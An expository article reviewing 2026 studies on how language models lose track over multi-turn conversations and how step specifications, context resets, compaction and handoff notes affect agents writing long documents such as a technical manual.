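Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated three things that users do in conversations. They reveal a missing detail, revise an earlier one or switch to a related task. For example, someone looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change the place to Brooklyn, or ask to book a table. The researchers took existing benchmark problems and invented earlier turns that led up to them, so the last turn always came down to the original problem and they could score it as usual. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for GPT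 5.1 and GPT 5.5, in that order:

| Task | Single message | Two details revealed | Two details revised | Two switches of task | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 98.0 / 99.0 | 97.0 / 96.0 | 96.5 / 97.0 | 87.0 / 87.5 | 82.0 / 80.5 |
| Database queries | 72.0 / 80.0 | 72.0 / 76.0 | 72.0 / 77.0 | 59.0 / 65.0 | 66.0 / 71.0 |
| Search | 49.0 / 65.0 | 45.0 / 46.0 | 47.0 / 61.0 | 45.0 / 62.0 | 34.0 / 57.0 |
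| Software repairs | 72.0 / 86.0 | 50.0 / 80.0 | 62.0 / 90.0 | 0.0 / 82.0 | 0.0 / 80.0 |

Revealing details late now lowers scores only slightly on maths and database queries, although it lowered GPT-4o's scores on both a lot in the original experiment. On search, it still lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 46%. Differences of a few points mean little, because the tests used only 200 maths problems, 100 database tasks, 100 search tasks and 50 software repairs. GPT 5.1's scores of zero on software repairs are partly due to the harness's limit of 100 tool calls per turn, which the model often reached.

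The losses on maths and databases are small compared with the average loss of 33% in the retest. But the retest used all six of the original kinds of task, including captions and summaries, while only two details arrived late in the maths and database tests. The experiments are too different to show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

Task switches did the most harm on maths and database queries. One cause is that the model loses track of the current request. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn of the maths conversations what the user now wanted, it was right 98% of the time with two reveals and 82% with two switches. On database queries with task switches, restating the current request in every message raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single message. A writer who requests section 7 and then section 8 in the same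 chat is also switching between related tasks, so each section may need a new chat as well as a complete specification.

Search adds another problem, because its results also depend on how the user words a request. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models and 750 questions that each required facts from several documents. Across seven search methods, the average loss was 11.7% when each search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest. Scores also became more erratic. When searches used all the messages, unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points out of 100. The best model in the test, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points, but Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

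Much of the loss in this experiment came from the wording. A clue might say that a series "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", which is harder to search for than a direct question. Averaged over the seven search methods, putting all the clues in one message lowered the score by about 5.8 points compared with the original question, and spreading them over several turns lowered it no further. The turns did some harm that doesn't show in this average, because they also gave the system extra searches and attempts at an answer, and only the best attempt counted. When both versions had found all the necessary documents, the conversation still scored 11.6 points lower.

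Three of the search methods first use a language model to pick out names and keywords. They lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points from the rewording, and restating all the clues could bring them back to their single-message scores. The other methods recovered only partly. If a step involves a search, its specification should therefore name things directly instead of describing them.

### The parts of a step specification

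A usable specification states the inputs, the form of the output, the constraints that the step shares with other steps, and a test of completion. The table adds shared constraints to the earlier example of section 7:

| Part | Section 7, "Cleaning the filter" |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The outline, the parts list and the engineers' notes on the filter |
| Output form | Two pages of numbered instructions, with one action in each |
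| Shared constraints | The name "lower filter"; the agreed layout for warnings; the 240-volt model only |
| Completion test | Every part name matches the parts list, and the warning to switch off the power comes before the first instruction |

Experiments that leave out part of a specification show what each part contributes, although most of them test whole tasks rather than the steps of a split one. The largest is by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, who adapted 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints vague or removed them. The goal covers the required result and what counts as finished, the context covers the inputs and sources, and the constraints say what the agent may do or access. Five models in four harnesses produced 20,160 runs, with these success rates in percent:

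| Specification | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal vague | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context vague | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints vague | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

If the goal or the context is missing, the agent usually fails to finish, and somebody will notice. Without the constraints, it finishes as often as before but breaks rules it never saw. The zero in the last row is partly due to the design, since each task included tools that made the rules easy to break. But the same thing can happen with the manual. If the specification doesn't give the agreed name for the filter, section 7 can look fine until someone reads it next to section 3.

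Agents rarely notice such a gap. Nobody answered their questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the fully specified runs. This raised success by 24 points when the goal was missing and by only 3 when the constraints were missing.

Inputs matter about as much as the goal. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted one or two details from tasks that agents could otherwise do. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved each of 100 tasks that required software tools at least once in three attempts. It solved 41% of those missing an input, such as which file to use, and 37% of those missing a constraint, such as a threshold. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it solved 84% and 78%. The researchers chose half of the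 tasks because agents always failed them without the deleted detail, so ordinary omissions should do less harm.

Vague wording can do more harm than leaving something out, but this seems to depend on whether anyone answers the agent's questions. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas a missing detail might prompt a question. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, missing details did more harm than vague wording. But when they estimated the success rate with questions answered, it was 36.6% for a missing goal and 31.6% for a vague one.

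Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tested the constraints that steps share, using 51 Python classes (a class is a set of functions that work on the same data). Two instances of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of the functions without seeing the other's work. One was instructed to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. The combined classes passed an average of 58.2% of their tests when both instances had a full description of every function, and 24.6% when they had only the functions' names and inputs. A phrase such as "add to the job_listings list" made both instances use a list, while "Publish positions" left each free to follow its own storage instructions.

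Even with a complete specification, the pair did worse than a single instance. A single instance that wrote the whole class from the full description passed 88.6% of the tests, but it had also seen the code that sets up the data, which the pair had not. In a follow-up experiment where all instances saw this code, the pair passed 70.8% and the single instance 88.4%. The opposing preferences were part of the experiment, so two ordinary requests would probably clash less often.

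None of these experiments isolates a completion test. The closest evidence is what happened when Chacón Sartori removed only the worked examples, which show a call to a function and the result it should return. The pair's score fell from 58.2% to 43.0%, a larger drop than from any later cut, and the single instance's from 88.6% to 77.8%. An example like this describes the output and also gives a way to check it, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped. (Criteria agreed before coding, like those in the sprint contract, are a practice that no experiment here tests separately.)

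### When the specification is wrong

The instances of Claude gave up their own preferences when the description named a data structure. They would presumably have done the same if it had named the wrong one, although Chacón Sartori didn't test this. Suppose that a shared plan is correct with probability $q$, that each of $n$ steps is then correct with probability $p$, and that an error in the plan spoils the result. The chance that everything is right is

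$$q \, p^n$$

With $q = 0.95$, $p = 0.99$ and 20 sections, this is about 78%. Perfect work on every section would raise it only to 95%. If the list of settled facts gives the wrong water pressure, comparing each section with the list will never catch the error.

Repairs depend on the specification too. In another experiment, Chacón Sartori had a further instance of Claude combine the incompatible halves of a class into one that worked. The result passed 88.9% of the tests with the full description and 52.7% without it, and a list of the conflicts between the halves didn't improve either score. If the description were wrong, the same procedure would tend to restore the error.

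A more detailed plan leaves the model less to guess at each step, but it also contains more statements that could be wrong. The plan for the manual should therefore specify the facts that several sections share and leave the rest to the individual requests. The writer should check those facts against the engineers' notes before requesting the first section, while correcting a wrong water pressure still means changing one line instead of rereading twenty sections.

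## What a context reset removes and what it loses

When the technical writer closes the chat that produced section 7 and opens a new one for section 8, the new chat contains neither the model's mistakes nor its useful work. A wrong water pressure from an abandoned draft can no longer affect section 8, but the new chat also won't show that the manual now uses the name "lower filter" unless the writer includes it in the request. Whether a reset helps depends on how much of the removed text the next step needs.

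### From one context to the next

An automatic harness follows the same routine. Once section 7 passes its test, the harness saves it to a file and prepares a handoff note, either by filling in a template or by having the model write one. It then discards the conversation, including the drafts, the tool results and any corrections the user made. It builds the next prompt from the specification of section 8, the note and the input files.

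Compaction usually happens in the middle of a task. In *RECAP* (2026), the harness pauses the work and has the model summarize progress, decisions, constraints, remaining work and critical data. The next context holds the original task, this summary and the latest action with its result. The harness discards everything else, including the previous summary, so from the second compaction on, each summary builds partly on an older one.

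Compaction is close to a reset with a handoff note written by the model. One practical difference is timing. Some harnesses compact only when the context is nearly full, and others do it at regular intervals. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that waiting leaves outdated or wrong text in the context for many steps, while compacting at regular intervals can interrupt a subtask and erase information the model still needs. A reset at the end of a specified step avoids the interruption because the step's output is already complete.

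A third option is to delete only the model's own messages and keep everything the user wrote. Jenny Huang and colleagues studied this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) and called it assistant omission. With $u$ for the user's messages and $a$ for the model's, the next call reads the following:

| Method | Context for the next reply |
|---|---|
| Full context | $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, u_t$ |
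| Omission | $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_t$ |
| Compaction | The original task, a summary and the latest exchanges |
| Reset | A specification, a handoff note and the next request |

Omitting the earlier context removes the errors that cause self-conditioning, and it requires no summary, which could introduce new errors. But it also deletes everything the model found out, decided or wrote.

### Rebuilding the context from the user's messages

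*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research, describes AC3, a system that tries to remove the errors without losing the useful work. AC3 calls a separate model, the analyser, twice. The first call contains only the system message and the user's messages, from which the analyser extracts a specification. The specification must keep every number, format and constraint, use the latest version of anything the user changed, and add no assumptions. The second call adds the assistant's replies, and the analyser checks them against the specification and lists what was right and what was wrong.

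The harness can use this analysis in three ways. Augment adds it to the conversation and deletes nothing. Reset replaces the conversation with a filled-in template containing the specification, the work judged correct and the user's latest message. Rewrite has a model write a new context from all the material. The default, Gated Reset, normally leaves the first two user turns alone and allows at most three resets per conversation.

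The main test used the conversations of Laban and Hayashi, in which a user reveals an instruction piece by piece. The researchers picked the instructions that GPT-5-mini had failed most often, replayed the recorded conversations and regenerated only the last reply. The table shows the percentage of correct replies:

| Context for the last reply | Maths | Code | Database queries | Function calls |
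|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| Augment | 80.0 | 52.6 | 32.0 | 47.8 |
| Gated Reset | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| Omission | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |

On code, Gated Reset raised the success rate from 15.8% to 64.4%. Omission did even better on three of the four tasks, because this test puts the entire instruction in the user's messages and nothing essential in the assistant's.

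Each figure comes from only 18 to 25 instructions, and testing only past failures can exaggerate a gain, since some would succeed on another try anyway. The researchers therefore also ran complete sets with GPT-5.4-mini. Reset raised the score from 56.1% to 75.7% on 107 database queries and from 83.0% to 92.0% on 100 code problems. These gains are smaller but more reliable. On the database queries, the same model scored 94.4% with the whole instruction in one message, so the reset recovered about half of the loss.

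Another reason to doubt the maths gain is that, in a larger test, 47% of the maths analyses already contained the answer, so the analyser had solved the problem for the assistant. When the analysis didn't contain the answer, the reset brought no measurable gain. On code and database queries, at most 1% of the analyses contained the answer, and the gains remained when those were excluded.

The benefit appears across several models. With GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, Reset beat the full conversation in 33 of 36 paired comparisons, which covered four tasks and three sets of recorded conversations. The average gain was 15.9 points. These were again selected failures, and the comparisons reuse the same 191 problems, so they are weaker evidence than 36 independent results would be. In a smaller test of four models, the exception was GPT-5 on function calls, where Reset lowered the score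 from 85% to 70%. The size of the gain also depends on the analyser. All five analysers tested with DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved its results, by between 12.9 points with GPT-4o-mini and 39.9 with Kimi-K2.6.

### Why a faithful summary didn't help

A reset also shortens the context and uses extra computation, and either could explain the gain. To test this, the researchers had a model summarise the conversation faithfully after each turn, without looking for errors. On the unselected database queries, this scored 53.3% with one extra call per turn and 47.7% with two, compared with 56.1% for the full conversation and 75.7% for Reset. The version with two calls used more computation than Reset.

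None of the 340 summaries flagged an error by the assistant. If the model has misread a requirement, a faithful summary passes the misreading to the next call in a shorter and perhaps more convincing form. But the conversations were short, so the result doesn't show that compaction is useless for the long sessions it is meant for.

AC3 doesn't select good passages with any precision either. The researchers added one true and one false statement to each of 126 conversations. The reset removed the false statement in 123 of them, but it also removed most of the true ones. They also took passages the assistant had written itself and reran the last turn with and without each one. Most passages made little difference, and a minority did the harm. The reset deleted all seven harmful passages it was tested on, but it kept only 5 of 66 passages overall and none of the useful ones.

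The gain therefore comes from the new specification, and the audit of earlier work may add little. In single runs on small samples, the assistant got 63% right on code and 40% on database queries when the analyser supplied only the specification, compared with 53% and 32% when it also supplied the audit. This helps the technical writer, who already has a specification for each section and doesn't need a model to reconstruct one.

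### Mistakes can spread to the model that checks them

Keeping the assistant's messages out of the first call turned out to be essential. The researchers repeated the test with Augment and let the analyser see the whole conversation when it extracted the specification. These are the percentages of correct replies:

| Analysis | Maths | Code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification from the user's messages alone, then audit | 80 | 53 | 32 |
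| Specification from the whole conversation, then audit | 40 | 11 | 8 |
| Specification and audit in a single call on the whole conversation | 55 | 21 | 4 |
| No analysis | 60 | 16 | 4 |

When the analyser could see the assistant's earlier replies, it copied their assumptions into the specification. On maths and code, the result was worse than with no analysis. Splitting the analysis into two calls made the problem worse, probably because the second call treated the faulty specification as correct. Splitting a job into steps can therefore amplify an error if the first step passes it on as fact.

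A more careful prompt didn't solve the problem. In another version, the analyser saw the whole conversation but had to list which requirements came from the user and treat the assistant's interpretations as hypotheses. On small separate samples, this version scored 40% on maths, 13% on code and 31% on database queries, compared with 80%, 40% and 54% for removing the assistant's messages.

A handoff note requested at the end of a long chat can repeat the model's misreadings, because they are still in its context when it writes the note. If the note says that a filter needs monthly cleaning, the writer can't tell from the note whether an engineer specified this or the model assumed it earlier in the chat. It is safer to take such facts from the engineers' notes and use the chat only for decisions made there.

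### When the model's messages hold the only record

Omission failed completely on tau2-bench, a test in which an agent helps a simulated customer with a telecom problem. The agent calls tools to look up settings and run diagnostics, and the conversation records the results only on the assistant's side. The researchers gave three models 19 problems each, three times over. The table gives the average success in percent:

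| Method | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 68.4 | 70.2 | 78.9 |
| Gated Reset | 57.9 | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Rewrite | 47.4 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
| Augment | 47.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 |
| Omission | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without its own messages, the agent had no diagnostic results, so it repeated the same lookups until it ran out of steps. This happened with every model, and no run succeeded. AC3 avoided this failure because the analyser records the tool results it receives, but no version of AC3 beat the full context.

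Gated Reset's deficit of 7 to 12 points could be due to chance in a test this small. Augment was significantly worse with all three models. It deletes nothing, so the added analysis itself must have done some harm. A bug had inserted badly formatted analyses into the agent's instructions, but in the one case the researchers report, fixing it changed the result by only 2.3 points.

A reset may also have had few errors to remove. One of the researchers read 11 failed runs of GPT-5-mini with the full context and judged that the model's earlier output had caused only one of the failures. In most of the others, the agent never tried the right solution or ran out of steps. This was one person's informal reading, but if it is right, a reset here would have removed few errors while discarding many diagnostic results.

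The researchers explain the opposite results by distinguishing self-contained turns from referential ones. A turn is self-contained if the user's messages so far are enough to produce a correct reply. It is referential if the reply depends on something that exists only in the assistant's messages, such as a draft, a decision or a tool result. "Write section 8 from these notes" is self-contained. "Make the second warning shorter" is referential, because the model has to see the warning to shorten it.

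Whether a turn is self-contained depends partly on how the user or harness writes the request. If the message includes the warning, a fresh context works as well as the old one. A complete specification makes a whole step self-contained by listing its inputs. The telecom agent could presumably also work after a reset if the harness saved the diagnostic results to a file and included them in the next prompt, though the researchers didn't test this.

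Ordinary conversations mix both kinds of turn. In one real conversation, a user trying to build a Java program with the tool Maven wrote that the same error was still appearing. With omission, the model suggested installation steps the user had already tried. With the full conversation, it partly repeated its earlier suggestions. After a reset, it had the correct part of the earlier diagnosis without the faulty part, and it suggested settings that the other two replies missed. The researchers chose this example because it favours their method.

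Their broader results on real conversations are less settled. GPT-5-mini, as the judge, rated Gated Reset's replies above those from the full conversation 83.8% of the time and above those from omission 86.1% of the time. But when four models judged another set of replies, only GPT-5-mini rated Reset above omission, while the other three rated omission higher. On another benchmark, in which a simulated user works through maths and programming problems with the assistant, the average scores of Reset, omission and the full conversation differed by at most three problems out of 40.

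### Smaller tests on websites and code

Deleting old replies helped only a little when a model built a website over several turns. In *FRONTALK*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 conversations in which a user asks for a website and adds features over ten turns. Claude 4 Sonnet did worse as the conversations got longer, so the researchers repeated 12 of them with lower token limits. When a conversation exceeded the limit, the harness deleted the model's oldest replies and kept all the user's instructions. The finished sites passed 42.0% of tests with a limit of 30,000 tokens and 47.8% with a limit of 10,000. They passed 76.1% when the model received all the instructions in one message, so the lower limit closed only about a sixth of the gap.

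The effect of the limit is also not quite clear. The researchers report truncation in 6% of the single-message runs, which had no older replies to delete, so truncation may also have cut off some outputs. A shorter history would help some other models less. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.0% of the tests over ten turns but only 57.2% with a single message.

Part of the remaining loss came from models overwriting features that already worked. GPT-4o copes fairly well with long contexts, but by the last turn it had lost 21.4% of the functions that had worked when it first added them. Repeating all the earlier instructions reduced this to 6.3%. When an agent also tested the site against every instruction and reported the faults before the model rewrote it, the loss fell to 0.4%. A model that edits a shared file can overwrite earlier work even in a fresh context, but a new section of the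 manual can't overwrite an old one if they are in separate files.

In programming, a fresh start after several failed attempts seems to help slightly. In *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) gave the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next up to four quick attempts at each of 225 exercises, showing it the test output after each failure. If all four attempts failed, Hudes turned on reasoning and allowed four more, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The new conversation included a short note that the model's quick attempts had not passed the tests.

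The model solved 222 and 219 exercises in the two runs with a new conversation, and 216, 215 and 217 in the three runs that kept the old one. Of the exercises still unsolved after the quick attempts, the runs with a new conversation solved 21 of 24 and 17 of 23, while the runs that kept the old one solved 15 or 16 of 24 to 26. But identical runs differed by up to four exercises, and the advantage was less consistent when Hudes switched after two quick attempts (222 and 219 with a new conversation, 220 and 216 without). Hudes calls it a likely modest benefit of uncertain size. These exercises suit a reset well because the task and its tests still exist in full after the conversation is gone.

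### Carrying over results instead of the action log

Agents that work for hours produce long logs of searches, tool calls, error messages and reasoning, and later steps rarely need most of this. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that divides everyday jobs, such as researching a topic and turning the results into a presentation, into at most six subtasks. At the end of each subtask, the model submits a short answer and names the files it has produced. Later subtasks receive these answers and files, but not the log of how the model produced them.

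In one job, the agent had to revise a slide deck about the language of flowers, using Wikipedia and a stock photo. The first subtask collected the text and images, and the second failed with a file error. The agent reported the failure, a checking step found that the new deck was missing, and a repair step built it from the material collected in the first subtask. The repair depended on the saved material and an accurate record that the edit had failed, both of which a handoff must preserve.

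Zheng and colleagues tested the harness on 104 jobs with the model GLM-5.2, switching off the division into subtasks, the final check with repair, or both:

| Version | Score (0 to 1) | Minutes per job | Tool calls per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 |

Dividing the job raised the score by 3.3 points and added ten minutes per job. The final check raised it by the same amount but added only two minutes. Using both raised the score by 5.0 points, less than the sum of the separate gains, so they probably fix some of the same failures. The simplest version still scored higher than the full version on 12 jobs.

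This experiment doesn't measure what the short answers and files contribute, because Zheng and colleagues left the memory functions on in every version. Without them, the context overflowed or the agent lost information it needed to finish. Dividing a job also reduces the work per call and gives the agent more chances to use its tools, so a cleaner context is only one possible reason for the higher score. The harness compacted the context in 35 of the 104 jobs. Jobs with more compactions didn't score lower, but this is a correlation, so it doesn't rule out some loss.

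Task-Decoupled Planning, the method of Li and colleagues, limits each subtask's context more strictly, to its own log and the results it depends on. In one example, a traveller wants to visit two cities in Illinois. One subtask picks the cities, and two others then look for flights and hotels. When the agent finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, it changes the plan only within the flight subtask and considers other transport. The hotel subtask's context never includes the failed search.

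That isolation would do harm if the missing flight meant choosing a different city, so a supervising call reviews the results after each round of subtasks. It can change the specifications of unfinished subtasks, add new ones or remove those that no longer make sense. The manual needs a similar review. If the writer finds while working on section 7 that the parts list is wrong, they should correct the shared facts before requesting section 8, because a fresh chat would contain nothing to show that its instructions were out of date.

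Li and colleagues compared their method with ReAct, in which the agent keeps one growing history, and Plan-and-Act, which makes a plan for the whole task and revises it as needed. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, in that order:

| Method | Trip planning (average of six measures, %) | Multi-document questions (% correct) | Simulated science experiments (reward out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
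| ReAct | 30 / 28 | 72 / 73 | 58.3 / 50.6 |
| Plan-and-Act | 25 / 26 | 57 / 48 | 45.4 / 49.7 |
| Task-Decoupled Planning | 34 / 30 | 73 / 69 | 56.2 / 53.2 |

The comparison with ReAct is the most relevant evidence on removing history, and its results are mixed. Task-Decoupled Planning did better in four of the six cases and worse in two, mostly by a few points. Fewer than 1% of its trip plans met every constraint. These comparisons change the planning method as well as the context, so they can't isolate the effect of removing the history.

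On the questions and the science experiments, the method produced 70% to 82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act, which may reconsider the whole plan after a local problem. Li and colleagues don't give the same comparison with ReAct. The results support leaving out the logs of unrelated subtasks to save work, but they are weak evidence that doing so makes the agent more accurate.

### What belongs in a handoff note

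Published prompts for handoff notes ask for much the same things. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the one from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, which requests progress, decisions, constraints, remaining work and any data needed to continue. The next model also learns that another model started the job and that it should avoid repeating finished work. A prompt in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) adds a heading for approvals, with the exact answer to each request. In *FOCUS* (2026), the model must copy figures, quotes and names exactly and say where each came from, with the warning that "anything you leave out is gone for good". For section 8 of the manual, a note along these lines could contain:

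| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules that still apply | 240-volt model only; the agreed layout for warnings |
| Decisions and their sources | The name "lower filter", from the parts list |
| Finished work | Section 7, with its file name |
| Exact values | The water pressure, copied from the engineers' notes |
| Approvals | The engineer's exact reply about the safety warning |
| Known errors | Section 3 still gives the old water pressure |
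| Next step | Write section 8 |

The row for known errors matters because a model repairs saved mistakes more often when a note identifies them, as Pakhomov and colleagues found. An agent that runs background programs also needs a list of them. The system in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) carries over its task list and a summary of running jobs at each compaction, so that it continues those jobs instead of restarting them.

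The original task should stay outside the summary, because each new summary could change the task's wording a little. In *MEMENTO* (2026), the harness adds the saved notes to the user's original request after a restart, and *RECAP* also keeps the original task prompt.

A handoff note can have good headings and still be a poor note. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one, the player must match two dials to the settings shown by lamps and press buttons in the right order. Eight agents played one life each, and each passed only a 300-character note to the next. The designers had written out all the rules within the same limit, but the agents still learned less than a single agent that kept its whole history, which shows that the handoffs themselves hurt learning.

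Asking the agents to record evidence, revise the previous note or keep a structured list of confirmed and rejected ideas made little difference. Giving the writer of each note the complete record of all earlier lives, while the next player still received only 300 characters, recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the games where it was largest, though the weakest of the three models tested this way gained less. A rule might become apparent only after several lives, so an agent that sees one life and a short note can't work it out.

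This seems to conflict with AC3, where the analyser did worse when it could read more of the conversation. A likely explanation is that the records differ. Liu's contained what appeared on screen and what the player did, but not the player's reasoning, while the assistant's messages in AC3 included its interpretations of the task, some of them wrong. No experiment has compared the two kinds of record directly, but the results fit the idea that a note should draw on observations, files and the user's words, and leave out the model's guesses.

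A harness can keep the full log on disk without putting it in every prompt. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a new coding agent starts with short files on the current state, decisions and open tasks, and can open selected parts of the log as needed. For the manual, the writer can keep the engineers' notes, the finished sections and a dated list of decisions in one folder. Before each new section, the writer makes a fresh note from that folder instead of editing the previous note, so a detail left out of the note for section 8 is still available for section 14.

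## Keeping a long document consistent when it is written in parts

No program can check a section of a manual the way it can check a move in the Tower of Hanoi. Each section can be accurate and clear while the manual explains the same job twice, uses two names for one component and refers to a list of error codes that it doesn't include. Much of a long document's quality depends on how its sections fit together, and a model that writes one section in a fresh context has no access to the others.

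### Outline, sections and revision

Systems that write reports, books and stories mostly follow the same procedure. A model or a person writes an outline, and the harness turns each entry into a specification for one section. The model writes the sections one after another or in parallel, with some record of the rest of the document in its context. Finally, a model reads the assembled draft and corrects faults that couldn't be seen in any single section.

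The designs differ mainly in what they give the model when it writes a section. *SearchArt* (2026), a system for research reports, provides the original request, one chapter's outline and the evidence for that chapter. *CogGen* (2026) also writes sections in parallel, but it includes the outline of the whole report in every call. *TVIR* (2026) writes sections in order and adds the titles, summaries and subsection headings of the finished ones. *RH-RAG* (2026) passes on a one- or two-sentence summary of the previous section and a summary of the whole document so far. Parallel writing is faster, but the model can't adjust a section to fit text that another call is still producing.

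The procedure comes from story generation, where researchers were working from plans by 2018. The best-known early systems to use large language models were Re3 (2022), which expanded and revised an outline, and DOC, which made the outline more detailed. In 2024, AgentWrite, part of the LongWriter project, planned a target word count for each paragraph and then wrote the paragraphs in order. *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this extended GPT-4o's output to 20,000 words. These systems finish the outline before they write the text, so a detail that the model invents in chapter 3 doesn't change the plan for chapter 9.

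### Planning during the writing

Xiong and colleagues built a system that alternates between planning and writing. It divides the job into three types of task: looking something up, working something out and writing text. It divides a task again if it is too big and otherwise carries it out immediately, so the system can use the result when planning the next one.

They tested the system on 2,000-word stories, using a set of 230 prompts. One baseline wrote the story in a single call. The other, Agents' Room, used four planning agents and five writing agents with fixed roles. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the stories in pairs, seven times in each order, and the researchers converted its verdicts into scores, where higher is better:

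| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0.270 | 0.025 |
| Agents' Room | 0.869 | 0.694 |
| Planning during the writing | 2.143 | 2.852 |
| Same system, whole plan made at the start | 1.100 | 0.918 |
| Same system, no task types | 0.717 | 0.512 |

When the system made the whole plan at the start, its score fell by about half with GPT-4o and two-thirds with Claude. On 60 prompts suited to longer stories, its advantage over Agents' Room grew as story length increased from 2,000 to 8,000 words, and a single call couldn't produce 4,000 words. The judge rated plot, creativity, development and language but didn't count contradictions, so the test can't show whether the stories were more consistent.

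The same method also did well on 100 requests for research reports. OpenAI's o1-preview scored the reports from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o, the method scored 4.79 for depth, compared with 4.30 for STORM, an earlier system that fixes its outline first, and 3.74 for a version without the recursive planning. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) describes a simpler way of changing the plan during writing. Its harness writes one to three chapters at a time and has the model repair the outline if sections are missing, redundant or in the wrong order.

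### Training a model to write the whole text

Many models stop too early when asked for a long text, which is one reason to write it in parts. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), when asked for 200 sections, GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 23 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 17. Newer models do better but still miss length targets. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), Wan and Chen asked for 10,000-word stories in a single call and accepted anything within 20% of that length. GPT-5.6 Luna met the target on 74% of first attempts and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 21%.

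Training can address this without a harness. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) further trained Qwen2.5-32B on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several versions of a text and their scores determine which behaviour the training strengthens. The score gave equal weight to length, overall quality and format. The format part penalised repetition, because otherwise a model can reach the required length by repeating nearly the same paragraph.

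The finished model, LongWriter-Zero, scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing tasks, compared with 8.68 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 8.60 for Claude Sonnet 4. On a second test, which rates models by how often they win direct comparisons, it scored 1,447 points, against 1,343 for the next-best models. Only 40% of the prompts in that test asked for more than 2,000 words, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the base for the quality score used in training. That could have favoured LongWriter-Zero, although human annotators also preferred it to two of its strongest competitors.

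LongWriter-Zero still writes a plan covering structure, style and audience before the text itself. Without the extra training on books, its rating was 1,221, and it fell to 668 when the researchers also removed the planning. Because the model writes the outline and the text in the same call, a writer can't correct the outline before the model starts on the text.

A later comparison found LongWriter-Zero about as consistent as SuperWriter, a good multi-step system, but one of the researchers had helped to build both, so the comparison isn't independent. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 story prompts to many systems and counted contradictions per 10,000 words. LongWriter-Zero had 0.67 in stories averaging 13,400 words. SuperWriter also had 0.67, but its stories were less than half as long. DOME, which builds a database of characters and events as it writes, had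 1.03. GPT-5 with reasoning wrote 9,050 words in a single call and had only 0.11. The study compares whole systems, so it doesn't show what splitting would add to GPT-5, but it does show that a long text written in one call can be very consistent.

### What each chapter needs from the earlier ones

Wan and Chen tested more directly what a harness should carry from chapter to chapter. Their two main methods used the same model and the same fixed outline, and neither put earlier chapters in the prompt. In the first, the model rewrote a summary of the story after every chapter. In the second, called NSTAgent, it kept a structured record with three lists: the current state of each character, past events that the outline doesn't mention, and unresolved plot threads, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question. After each chapter, the model replaced the entries for characters who had changed,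 added new events and threads, and deleted the threads it had resolved. It could also search earlier chapters and correct errors in them.

The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
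| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

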